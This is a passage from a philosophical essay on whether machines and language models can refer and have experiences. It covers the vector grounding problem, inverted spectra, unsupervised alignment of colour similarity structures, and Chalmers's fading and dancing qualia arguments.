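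Lerchner directs his objection at experience. He calls it a "transduction fallacy" to suppose that connecting a computer to the world could make it a subject of experience. In Bishop and Nasuto's account of the argument, a robot works in three stages:

1. Sensors turn light, heat or pressure into voltages, and a converter, which somebody has calibrated, turns the voltages into digits.
2. A program manipulates the digits.
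3. Motors turn the resulting digits back into physical force.

The program operates entirely in the second stage. A camera might turn the light from a tomato into 0.6 volts and then into 0110, but the program receives only 0110, just as it would if someone had typed the digits. Lerchner concludes that the program is as cut off from the world as the man in the Chinese room, and that handling such digits can't produce a subject with experiences.

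This argument doesn't require the robot's symbols to lack reference. The state 0110 could have the function of indicating red even if there is nothing it is like to be the robot. Lerchner might say that this function comes from the person who calibrated the converter, just as a fuel gauge's function comes from its designer. But a robot could adjust its own converter by trial and error, and its thresholds would then depend on what had worked, not on anyone's decision about what they should mean.

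Strix Research, a personal website, objects that the argument "seems to prove too much", because it would also count against sensory processing in animals. The retina turns light into electrical signals, and no light reaches the visual cortex. Lerchner can reply that the robot's program, unlike the activity of the cortex, is only a description of a physical process. But this reply depends on his earlier argument that computation exists only for a mapmaker. If that argument succeeds, a camera won't help the computer to have experiences, but if it fails, the three stages give us no further reason to think that the robot lacks them.

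Bishop and Nasuto support Lerchner with a distinction from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. A signal, such as five volts in a circuit, causes things to happen, while a symbol stands for something. They say that no amount of causal structure can produce a symbol, and that robots therefore handle only signals. But defenders and critics of function-based theories disagree about whether the right kind of causes and effects can make something a symbol, and the distinction doesn't settle that dispute.

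### Language models

A language model seems to be in an even worse position than Searle's robot, because its original training data is text. It represents each word, or part of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. During training it predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a system to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one castaway's place, but it has never seen the things they write about, such as coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this difficulty the vector grounding problem, because it concerns vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind.

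"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that people call grounding. Four of them link a word only to further representations: sensory representations, other words, a store of facts, or what two speakers have agreed the word means. The fifth, referential grounding, links the word to the thing it represents, and the paper argues that the grounding problem is about this kind.

They say that the links among words are not enough, even when they match relations in the world. A language model's vectors for colour words are arranged somewhat as colours are, but matches of this kind are too easy to find. Whether a rich enough structure could single out one translation by itself is a separate question. Drawing on theories of content like those of Dretske and Millikan, they also require a causal connection through which the model's states carry information about the world, and a history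 that gives those states the function of carrying it.

For the causal connection, they appeal to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their knowledge comes through a chain of speakers from people who have. A model trained on those speakers' words is another link in the chain, and the octopus is likewise connected to coconuts through the castaways. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a similar account of reference, based on the traces that people's use of words to refer has left in text and that training turns into stable relations among numbers.

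It is harder to show that a model has the right kind of function. Predicting the next word is a task about text, and a model can succeed at it by predicting a false sentence that somebody wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, partly for truthfulness, another model learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing answers that fit the facts, so that a false answer counts as a failure even if it is a likely piece of text.

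But the people doing the ranking can only reward what they believe to be true. Suppose most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training will favour "Sydney", and we can say either that the model fails to state the facts or that it succeeds in stating what its judges believe. This is the frog's problem again, with the judges' opinion in place of the small dark thing and the truth in place of food. The model could still have the function of stating the facts, just as the beaver's slap means danger despite many false alarms, but that doesn't rule out the second description. The second description is less plausible when the feedback comes from running a program the model has written, because the program works or fails regardless of what anyone believes.

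Even if a model's answers have the function of being true, it doesn't follow that a particular pattern inside it stands for uranium. Researchers would have to show that the pattern carries information about uranium and that the model uses that information. They look for the same kinds of evidence in experiments on the frog's eye and the monkey's brain. A simple case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that it came to represent the state of the board, which it had never received as input, and used this to predict legal moves. They suggest more tentatively that such a model has acquired a function concerning the game as well as one concerning text.

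The same two requirements give surprising results for machines with eyes and bodies.

| System | What it does | Does training or use hold it to a standard about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Text model with human feedback | Answers questions | Yes, through judgements of truthfulness |
| CLIP | Matches pictures with captions | No, only through matching pairs |
| SayCan | A language model breaks a request into steps for a robot | Not through the robot, whose successes don't retrain the language model |
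| Agent trained by Hill and colleagues | Learns in a virtual room that an object is a "dax", then fetches it | Yes, through reward for fetching the right object |

On this account, a camera or an arm is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Reference depends on whether success and failure in the world shape what the system's states do. In a later blog post that shares the paper's title, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now more often handle images and work inside systems that use tools. By their criterion, these additions help only if the results affect the model's learning or set a standard for the task it is doing.

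Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that only referential grounding bears on the problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. I think they make a good case for the causal connection but a weaker one for the function, for the reason the Sydney example shows. In any case, the objection that a language model has only words isn't decisive, since a person's thoughts about uranium usually depend on words too.

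### What a state refers to and what it is like

A tomato-sorting machine in a packing plant enters state 0110 when it detects red light. This state opens a gate for ripe fruit, and the machine adjusts its threshold whenever a later inspection finds a green tomato in the wrong box. On a theory like Dretske's, 0110 plausibly represents something about tomatoes, though it may be indeterminate whether the state represents redness or ripeness. But few people would infer that tomatoes look red to the machine.

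Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and they warn against inferring consciousness from the fact that a system's states have meaning of their own. They point out that certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges but don't know anything about them.

Representationalists don't have to say that the sorting machine sees red. Tye requires a representation to be poised to affect beliefs and desires, and the machine has neither. But even if the dictionary problem were solved, the conditions he adds would still have to account for the difference between representing red and seeing it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality would say that the machine has no original content, because it has no experiences. They can accept every causal and historical fact about its gate and its threshold and still deny that those facts are enough for 0110 to be about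 tomatoes.

Harnad distinguishes reference from experience. He proposes two tests for a system's symbols. The symbols must combine according to rules in a way that we can interpret systematically, and the system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he says, its behaviour in the world fixes what its symbols mean, without anyone having to interpret them. But he adds that this is "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning", and that we can't hope to get any closer. The last remark is about what we could find out, not what would determine a robot's experiences.

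Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make a related exception in their dictionary study. They think that definitions can convey almost anything to someone who already knows a few hundred words, but not a new sensation. Nobody can learn what ochre looks like or how vinegar smells from a definition alone. Someone has to show us things that are ochre and things that aren't, which teaches us what the word applies to. In a footnote they add that we can't know for certain whether two people who behave in the same way have identical experiences. Two people might learn "red" from the same tomatoes and agree about every new case, so that the word refers to the same colour for both of them, but that colour might still look different to each of them.

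## Whether relations among experiences determine their qualities

Suppose Ann and Ben always agree about which things are red, but tomatoes look to Ann the way grass looks to Ben, and grass looks to her the way tomatoes look to him. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. John Locke described a similar case in 1689, with violets and marigolds. He thought nobody could discover it, because one person's mind can't pass into another's body to see how things look from there. If two people with the same functional organisation could have inverted spectra, functional organisation doesn't determine how red looks.

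Structuralists about quality reply that colours are related to one another by similarity. Red looks more like orange than like green, and purple looks a little like both red and blue. On the structuralist view, an experience has the look of red because of its place in the whole web of such similarities, much as a middle child is a middle child because of her siblings. Nothing outside the web is needed to pair the experience with "red". The view makes qualities relational but not observer-relative, since red can look similar to orange for Ann whether or not anyone interprets her.

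Structuralism would also give functionalists the premise they need to connect positions in a machine table with how things look. If the table determines which experiences are similar, for instance by determining which colours a person confuses, and if similarities determine qualities, then the table determines qualities too. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* distinguishes this kind of structuralism from a more modest kind, on which we can know only the structure of experience. The modest kind doesn't help functionalists, because it allows an inverted spectrum that nobody could discover.

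### Triangles and colour circles

If a creature had only three colour experiences, we could draw them as the corners of a triangle, with a longer side for a greater difference. The triangle's shape determines how many ways we can match the corners of an unlabelled copy to those of the original while keeping every distance the same.

| Structure | Matchings that preserve every distance |
|---|---|
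| Triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Triangle with sides 4, 4 and 3 | 2 |
| Triangle with sides 4, 4 and 4 | 6 |
| Circle of twelve evenly spaced hues | 24 |

In the 3-4-5 triangle, each corner lies between a different pair of side lengths, so it has only one possible match. In the isosceles triangle, the two corners at the ends of the short side can swap. In the equilateral triangle, the first corner can match any of three, the second either of the remaining two, and the third only the last, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match them. On the circle, red can match any of the twelve hues, and the others can then follow in either direction, which gives 12 × 2 = 24 ways.

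An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that preserves every relation among them. Leaving every element in place is always an automorphism. The 3-4-5 triangle has no others, and the circle has 23 others.

Ann's inversion can stay hidden only if it is an automorphism. Let d(x, y) be how different the colours x and y look to Ben, and suppose that each colour x looks to Ann the way another colour, f(x), looks to Ben. Then x and y look as different to Ann as f(x) and f(y) look to him. For the two of them to agree on every comparison, we need

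d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y

If human colours formed an even circle, Ann's colour experiences could be rearranged in 23 ways without anyone noticing, but if they formed a shape as lopsided as the 3-4-5 triangle, any rearrangement would change what she said about which colours were alike.

### Is human colour space lopsided?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several features of human colour vision that rule out simple inversions. One is that red, yellow, green and blue each have a shade that contains no trace of any other hue, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. If someone's colour experiences were shifted an eighth of the way around the hue circle, pure red would look orange to them, and they would say that the purest "red" looked like a mixture.

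A half-turn avoids this problem by exchanging red with green and blue with yellow. But colours also differ in lightness and saturation (vividness), and the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. After a half-turn, Ann would say that the most vivid "blues" were lighter than the most vivid "yellows". People can also tell apart more shades between blue and red than between green and yellow, so some of the purplish shades that Ben can distinguish would look the same to Ann.

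The psychologist Stephen Palmer found three other inversions that avoid the difficulty with vivid yellows. The first swaps red with green, the second swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all three swaps. These have problems too. The uneven number of shades would reveal a red-green swap. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, but dark blue still looks blue, so someone with blue and yellow swapped would describe dark things oddly.

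This is good evidence that people would notice any large rearrangement of human colours, but weaker evidence that they would notice a small one. Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, suggests that one person's colour wheel might be rotated two degrees from everybody else's. That shift would preserve every relation on a perfectly even wheel, and on an uneven one it would change some distances, though perhaps by too little for anyone to detect. Brown thinks such small differences are probably common. Functionalism is the view that functional organisation fixes quality, so these differences would count against it as much as a complete inversion would. A functionalist can answer that a difference too small for Ann to report might still affect how her visual system works.

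Functionalism is also supposed to hold for every possible system, so even one possible creature with a symmetrical colour space would challenge it. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that we know roughly what it is like to see only in black, white and grey, as in old films, and that the greys can be reversed. Block imagined people much like us who give light green its own name as readily as we call light red "pink". David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon replied that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical.

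A structuralist has a reason to want Hilbert and Kalderon to be right. Suppose a creature's experiences form an equilateral triangle, so that all three corners have the same relations to the rest. If a quality is only a place described by its relations, it is hard to see how the creature could have three different qualities. The structuralist could say that there are three qualities but no fact about which of one creature's three is the same as which of another's. This is consistent but gives up the claim that relations alone determine which quality is which.

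Brown offers a way to argue that there is such a fact. If the things that looked red yesterday looked green to you this morning, you would notice, and you might drive through a red light. Brown asks what contradiction there could be in supposing that somebody has been that way since birth. But you would notice the change by comparing today's experiences with yesterday's, so it alters the relation between what you see and what you remember. Someone inverted from birth has no experiences from before the inversion to compare, so a structuralist can deny that she differs from anybody else.

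The asymmetry of human colours doesn't help against another version of Locke's case. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, notes, following Block, that your qualities could differ from mine without being a rearrangement of them. Ann might have a range of colour experiences that Ben has never had, with exactly the same distances among them, just as a brass triangle and a string triangle can both have sides of 3, 4 and 5. Matching his colours to hers would then not map his colours onto themselves, so the argument about automorphisms doesn't apply.

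Rapaport defends a functional theory of qualities by comparing them with numbers. Mathematicians can build the number 3 out of sets in more than one way, for instance as {{{∅}}} or as {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, and arithmetic works equally well with either. In the same way, he says, some physical state in a person or a computer plays the role of red. The comparison is apt, but opponents of the functional theory can use it too. Arithmetic is the same whichever set plays the role of 3, but Locke's question was whether it makes a difference which experience plays the role of red.

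### Matching colours without labels

Scientists who compare two people's colour experiences usually pair them by stimulus, so that Ann's experience of a tomato is matched with Ben's. This assumes that the tomato looks the same colour to both of them, which Locke questioned. In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to find the pairing using only the similarities among colour experiences, a procedure called unsupervised alignment.

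They used a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It starts with two tables of distances, D for one set of colours and D′ for the other, and no information about which colour in one set goes with which in the other. A matching is a table of weights, Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is how much of colour i in the first set goes with colour k in the second. The aim is to choose the weights that minimise

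Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l

The bracket is zero when i and j are as far apart as their partners k and l, and the total grows as these distances differ more. The weights must assign every colour in full, so a matching can't lower the total by leaving out colours that are hard to match.

For example, one 3-4-5 triangle has sides AB = 3, BC = 4 and CA = 5, and another has XY = 3, YZ = 4 and ZX = 5. If each corner has a single partner in the other triangle, the weights are 1/3 for partners and 0 otherwise. Each side appears twice in the sum, so the sum is 2/9 of the total squared differences in length between matched sides.

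| Partners of A, B, C | Squared disagreements for AB, BC, CA | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Y, X, Z | 0, 1, 1 | 0.44 |
| Z, Y, X | 1, 1, 0 | 0.44 |
| Y, Z, X | 1, 1, 4 | 1.33 |
| Z, X, Y | 4, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| X, Z, Y | 4, 0, 4 | 1.78 |

Only the first row has zero mismatch, so the distances identify the right matching. If the triangles were equilateral and the same size, all six rows would have zero mismatch and the method would have no basis for choosing among them. With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to check. The program therefore started from 200 different random matchings, improved each one step by step, and kept the result with the smallest mismatch.

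Participants worked online, on their own screens. On each trial, they saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different the discs looked on an eight-point scale. Ninety-three colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour with itself. That is too many for one sitting, so each participant rated at most 162. After excluding people who were inattentive or didn't finish, Kawakita and colleagues had 426 participants with typical colour vision. They also recruited people who described themselves as colour-blind, and tested them with plates of coloured dots that form numbers. They excluded people who read too many of the plates that require typical vision, and people who failed plates that colour-blind people can read, whom they suspected of faking. That left 257, most of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness.

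The researchers pooled ratings from groups of 128 people and aligned pairs of groups, repeating each comparison with 20 random selections. They used the colour names only afterwards, to score the matchings.

| Groups | Best match is the same colour | Same colour in the top three | Same colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
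| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The first row supports the claim that human colour space is lopsided. If swapping red and green had preserved the distances just as well, the method would often have swapped them, and the matching rates would have been much lower. But no analysis of ratings could rule out an undetectable inverted spectrum, because a person who had one would by definition give the same ratings as everyone else. The group data also hide differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would require more than 4,000 judgements from each.

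The third row is harder to interpret. In the colour-blind groups' ratings, reds and greens lie close together, as we would expect. The rest of the structure is much the same as in the typical groups' ratings, and in one comparison the colour-blind and typical tables of distances had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues found that pairs of tables with a correlation of about 0.7 could give anything from a nearly perfect matching to one no better than chance. A local difference between two structures can therefore make a quite different overall matching fit best. So a rate of 3.8% doesn't mean that 96% of colours look different to colour-blind people. The colour-blind participants also used a different rating scale, from −4 to 4 without zero instead of from 0 to 7, though this could hardly explain why reds ended up next to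 greens.

Structuralism has its own problem with partial differences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that a single difference in a structure changes relations throughout it. If the relations determine the qualities, blue must look different to a colour-blind person too, even if the part of her visual system that deals with blue is normal, because blue stands in different relations to red and green. A structuralist could accept this. Or she could say, more plausibly, that nearly the same place gives nearly the same quality, but then she needs a way to measure how near two places in different structures are.

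Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. Even this conjecture assumes that the ratings reflect only how the colours look. Two people to whom everything looked the same might still rate pairs differently if one paid more attention to lightness and the other to hue. Kawakita and colleagues warn that a rating may also reflect what a person knows about colours. In a related study, Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's ratings with adults'. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that noisier data from the younger children can account for the apparent differences, and doubt that the ratings reveal anything about qualities.

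Ratings don't have to behave like distances either. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* allows for asymmetric judgements, such as that pink is more like red than red is like pink. The side lengths of a triangle can't represent this asymmetry without arrows added between the corners. This would suit a structuralist, because one-way relations remove symmetries. The two ends of the short side of an isosceles triangle, for instance, can't be swapped if an arrow runs from one to the other.

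### What a successful match shows

The same method works on systems without eyes. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared people's colour judgements with those of large language models. The similarity structure from recent models was close enough to that of people with typical colour vision that the two could be aligned without labels. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious.

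Engineers have done something similar between language models. A model can turn a passage of text into a single vector, called an embedding, but two models trained separately give the same passage different numbers. In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text. The program learned to make its translations hard to distinguish from the second model's own embeddings, to preserve the distances between embeddings, and to recover the original when translating back. The translations came close to the second model's own embeddings of the same texts, and revealed much about the texts' subject matter.

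The discussion of dictionaries raised a doubt about whether a rich enough structure could single out a translation by itself. These results show that it sometimes can, at least when the two systems learned from similar material. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, however, people's visual judgements of materials matched their verbal descriptions for broad categories but not item by item.

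But a translation of this kind only pairs the states of one system with the states of another. Someone who reads neither Chinese nor Japanese could compile a perfect dictionary between them without knowing what any word meant. Something that has no experiences can also match perfectly. If we printed the average ratings from one of the groups with typical colour vision, the sheet of paper would align perfectly with that group, and far better than any second group of people did.

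A structuralist will say that the printout doesn't count, because its figures are not similar to one another in the way that experiences are. That is surely right, but it means that the structure alone isn't enough. We also have to say which relation has the structure.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, Newman raised this problem for Russell's view of physics. He wrote, in a passage that Kleiner quotes, that "[a]ny collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure", provided there are enough of them.

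Any three things can be given the structure of a 3-4-5 triangle. For example, we can pair a spoon, a teacup and the moon with the triangle's corners, and define the "distance" between any two of them as the distance between their corners. In mathematics, a relation is only a list of which things go together, so this relation exists, and the three objects have the structure of the triangle. If we describe Ann's colour experiences only by saying that some relation or other among them has the structure of Ben's, our description is true of any 93 experiences, including 93 different itches, so it specifies only how many there are.

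Making the structure asymmetric doesn't avoid the problem, since we can impose an asymmetric structure as easily as a symmetric one. This resembles Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton, and in both cases the remedy is to restrict which ways of assigning structure count.

One restriction allows only natural relations, the kind a good science would mention. David Lewis introduced this idea, and Chalmers accepts a version of it for experience. Kleiner objects that scientists revise what they count as natural as science advances. He also doubts that experiences have mathematical relations built into them. Nobody experiences colours as a metric space, although a metric space is useful for describing them.

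Functionalists have a more specific restriction, because the relations in a machine table are causal. The spoon, the teacup and the moon don't affect one another in a 3-4-5 pattern, whatever we write down. We could say that two of Ann's states are similar to the extent that she is liable to mistake one for the other, which is a fact about her that relabelling can't change. This answers Newman's objection as far as organisation is concerned.

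A structure of relations doesn't yet give us qualities. A machine that sorts paint samples might mistake red for orange more often than for green, and its errors might have the same structure as Ann's. If that shared structure were enough to fix qualities, red would look to the machine as it does to Ann. But many people would say that nothing looks any way to the machine, a possibility philosophers call absent qualia. Integrated information theory leaves a related question unanswered, namely which part of a cause-effect structure is the look of red and which is the sound of a bell. Chalmers calls this the theory's Rosetta Stone problem.

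We can instead say that the relation is felt similarity, the likeness Ann is aware of when she sees red beside orange. This excludes spoons and printouts, but the description now presupposes that Ann has experiences, and it may still not determine their qualities. The twelve notes in an octave could be arranged in a circle like the twelve hues, with neighbouring notes equally alike. The two circles would have the same structure of felt similarity, even though hearing C sharp is not like seeing orange.

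Kawakita and colleagues suggest including relations across the senses. A note may seem a little like a colour, but it is usually more like other notes. They hold that, in general, the more relations we include, the more precisely we can characterise an experience. This helps only if the extra relations are uneven. If every note were equally unlike every hue, the circle of notes and the circle of hues could each still turn or flip independently in 24 ways, and the two circles could also change places, giving 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 automorphisms. Human senses are much less regular than this, and the whole of a person's experience may well have only the trivial automorphism. That would rule out any undetectable rearrangement of her experiences, but someone else could still have the same structure with different qualities throughout.

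Kleiner proposes a more careful definition of what it is for experience to have a structure. A relation among experiences counts as part of that structure only if a further felt property goes with it, such as the felt similarity of two shades of red. This property must survive a change of experience if and only if the relation does. An arbitrary list of pairs has no such property, so Newman's trick fails.

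As Kleiner points out, the definition excludes any single relation that has only the trivial automorphism. This is a problem for structuralists, who want such a relation because it would rule out inversions. But he allows several relations to have only the trivial automorphism jointly, even though none does by itself. In the 3-4-5 triangle, "differs by 3" holds only between A and B, so exchanging A and B preserves it. A similar exchange preserves each of "differs by 4" and "differs by 5", but only the identity preserves all three relations. A structuralist can therefore avoid the problem by counting each degree of similarity as a separate relation.

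Kleiner's definition gives some content to claims about the structure of experience, but it mentions felt properties, so a functionalist who adopts it has to add that felt similarity is a causal relation. For example, two shades looking alike to Ann would be the very same thing as her being liable to confuse them, group them together and react to them in similar ways. Felt similarity and these tendencies do go together in people. Whether they are the same thing depends on whether felt similarities could change or vanish while all of a system's causal relations stayed the same.

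## Whether experience survives replacing or removing parts of the mechanism

In 1978 Block described a system that would have the causal relations of a human mind but, it seems, no felt similarities or other feelings. In it, the population of China does the work of a robot body's brain for an hour. Each person has one simple job, such as handling a single entry in an enormous machine table. The three-state machine with the pressure pad would need only six people. One of them would wait until a signboard showed B and nobody was pressing the pad, then sound the hum and change the sign to C. With enough people, and radios connecting them to the body, the population could go through the same states as a person with a toothache.

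If there is no toothache in this system, apart from any the citizens have, then it is a case of absent qualia, and organisation is not enough for experience. In *The China Brain*, the abridged version of his paper, Block claims only that there is a "prima facie doubt" whether the system has mental states, and especially whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce a toothache, and yet they do. We can trust our reaction to the population only if we already have reason to think that a population is the wrong sort of thing to feel pain, which is what the example was meant to show. Block answers that each of us knows from our own case that brains have experiences, so we can set aside the doubt about brains but not the one about China. That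 is true, but the remaining doubt isn't evidence that the population feels no pain. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, sides with Chalmers on this point, although he rejects computational theories of consciousness. He cannot understand how pulses of water in pipes could cause a toothache, but he understands no better how pulses in neurons do.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

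Chalmers tries to get beyond these intuitions by arguing for organisational invariance, his principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. By "fine-grained" he means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

Suppose the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of Chalmers's brain, which he calls Robot, has the same organisation as the original but no experience. His argument then runs as follows:

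1. Surgeons could get from Chalmers to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so that every brain in the series has the same organisation.
2. Over the series, experience would either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
3. It would not vanish at a single replacement, because no known law of nature has sudden jumps of that kind.
4. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series would have faint experiences and judge them to be vivid.
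5. A rational conscious person who is paying attention is not so badly wrong about his own experience.
6. So experience would neither vanish nor fade, and Robot has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble. When we fall asleep, our experience and our ability to describe it both fade, but Joe is as alert and articulate as ever.

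Step 4 assumes that Joe's judgements depend on his organisation, but Searle imagined a patient whose judgements don't. As the chips go in, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's new belief that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle can hardly suppose that the chips produce the belief.

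Step 5 is easier to resist. Some people who lose their sight insist that they can still see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. But Joe counts as unimpaired only because his organisation is intact. If experience depends on living tissue, the chips might cut him off from his own experience without affecting his reasoning. All our evidence that people are good judges of their experience comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Someone who distrusts everything Robot would say about its experiences needs a reason to trust Joe, who says the same things through the same processing. Chalmers points out that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious. That makes Joe's mistake stranger, but being conscious of pale pink doesn't by itself let him find out that it is pale.

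If step 5 holds, the argument also applies to replacements not made of silicon. The surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person, or with a full-sized person outside the skull who has a radio, and the series would end with something like Block's population.

### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument doesn't rule out an inverted spectrum. People whose experiences are partway between red and blue could still see colours as vivid and varied as they claim, so they need not be wrong about anything. Chalmers has a separate argument for this case.

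Suppose that a silicon copy of Ann's brain sees blue where she sees red. Surgeons replace her brain with chips, a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable differences are too few to get from red to blue, so at least one of these replacements must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, let it be the first. Now suppose the surgeons leave that tenth of Ann's brain in place and install the chips beside it, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest. Ann looks at an apple while they flip the switch back and forth. The apple looks blue to her, then red, then blue again. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she says nothing, feels no surprise and continues her train of thought.

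This argument assumes that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in her experience. That is more plausible than the premise about Joe, because the change is sudden and happens while she is watching. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, still rejects it. He argues that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input as before, it is not at all absurd that introspection should miss a real difference. Chalmers claims only that the case is much less plausible than the alternative, not that it is contradictory. But Schwitzgebel's point weakens even this claim, because it gives a straightforward explanation of why Ann would notice nothing. Carrying out the experiment would not help, since both sides predict that she would report a steady red.

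Chalmers adds that if such changes in experience were possible, they might be happening to us now. The molecules in our brains change constantly while the cells do the same jobs, and he sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should affect experience if this turnover doesn't. Someone who ties experience to living matter can reply that the cells stay alive as their molecules change, whereas silicon isn't alive.

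Chalmers also concedes that the argument doesn't exclude a shift as small as the two-degree rotation of the colour wheel that Brown suggested, since it would pass unnoticed, unless colour experience depends on an area small enough to replace all at once. He accepts too that the argument doesn't count against theories like Dretske's, on which experience depends partly on history, because flipping a switch can't change Ann's past. He claims only that organisation determines experience given the laws of nature, and thinks it may still be logically possible for two systems with the same organisation to differ in experience.

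### What a chip would leave out

Lerchner objects to the replacements themselves, because a chip that copied only a neuron's electrical firing would leave out its metabolism and its chemical exchanges with the rest of the body. He compares it to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a real heart does, so patients who have one often suffer subtle problems. He says that experience would fade as the chips went in, and that this would be no mystery, because the surgeons would be removing the physical processes that produce it.

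The artificial heart gives us a reason to make the replacement more detailed, but it doesn't show that no amount of detail would be enough. The patients have problems because their artificial hearts don't release hormones that act elsewhere in the body, and a better one could. Chalmers's chip already takes in and gives out chemical ions as well as electrical signals, and he would also replace the glial cells that surround neurons if they turned out to matter. If a chip lacked some of a neuron's effects on other cells, it might change the brain's organisation, and then the principle would not apply.

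This still leaves whatever a neuron does that has no effect outside it. Suppose a neuron fires more slowly when it is short of sugar. A battery-powered chip could measure the sugar around it, calculate how a neuron would respond, and slow down by the same amount. Every other cell would receive the same signals at the same times, but the chip would not be starving. To copy the starvation too, we could replace the neuron's inner parts with devices that used up fuel and rebuilt one another. The more of this we copied, the closer we would come to a living cell made of unusual materials. Lerchner might accept such a cell, because he allows that a non-biological system with the right physical constitution could be conscious.

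A finer-grained replacement therefore answers the part of Lerchner's objection that concerns missing effects. It can't answer someone who thinks that starving and calculating the effects of starvation contribute differently to experience, even when nothing else in the brain responds differently. But that person still has to say what the uniforms look like to Joe, half of whose neurons are alive. Saying that the surgeons have removed something doesn't settle whether he sees red, pink or nothing. Lerchner is also wrong to call the chip "causally inert", because it makes the next neuron fire.

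Perhaps only neurons can do everything neurons do. Chalmers accepts that, if so, there could be no silicon copies for his principle to apply to. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise points out that the principle is compatible with every conscious system being made of neurons, glia and the like, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from having the right organisation. Specifying the organisation in more detail makes the principle easier to defend, but also makes it less likely that a computer could have that organisation.

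### Keeping the run and removing the rest

Chalmers keeps a system's organisation and changes its material. Maudlin and Bishop keep everything that happens during one run of a machine but interfere with parts that would have acted only if the run had gone differently.

We can build a small version of Maudlin's example from the three-state machine. Suppose the machine starts in A and receives pressure, then no pressure twice, then pressure again. It beeps, hums, stays silent, then beeps again. A music box with pins on a drum could make the same sounds at the same ticks, but it would make them no matter what happened to the pad, so it does not implement the machine. We add spare copies of the original machine, with a block jamming the gears of each one.

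| Tick | Pressure in the original run | Sound from the drum | State of the spare waiting at this tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Beep | A |
| 2 | No | Hum | B |
| 3 | No | Silence | C |
| 4 | Yes | Beep | A |

If the pressure is the same as in the original run, the drum plays to the end before any spare moves, and then a fifth spare, set to B, takes over. If someone presses the pad at tick 2, a catch stops the drum and frees the spare set to B, which beeps and stays in B, as the machine table requires. If we count the drum as being in the state listed for each tick, the whole device follows the table whatever happens to the pad. But during the original run only the drum does anything.

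Maudlin's device, Olympia, replays one run of a program that is supposed to be enough to produce a toothache. An arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling and emptying them in the right order. Beside each trough is a spare copy of Klara, a machine that can run the whole program. A float in each trough would release the spare if the water were not at the expected level.

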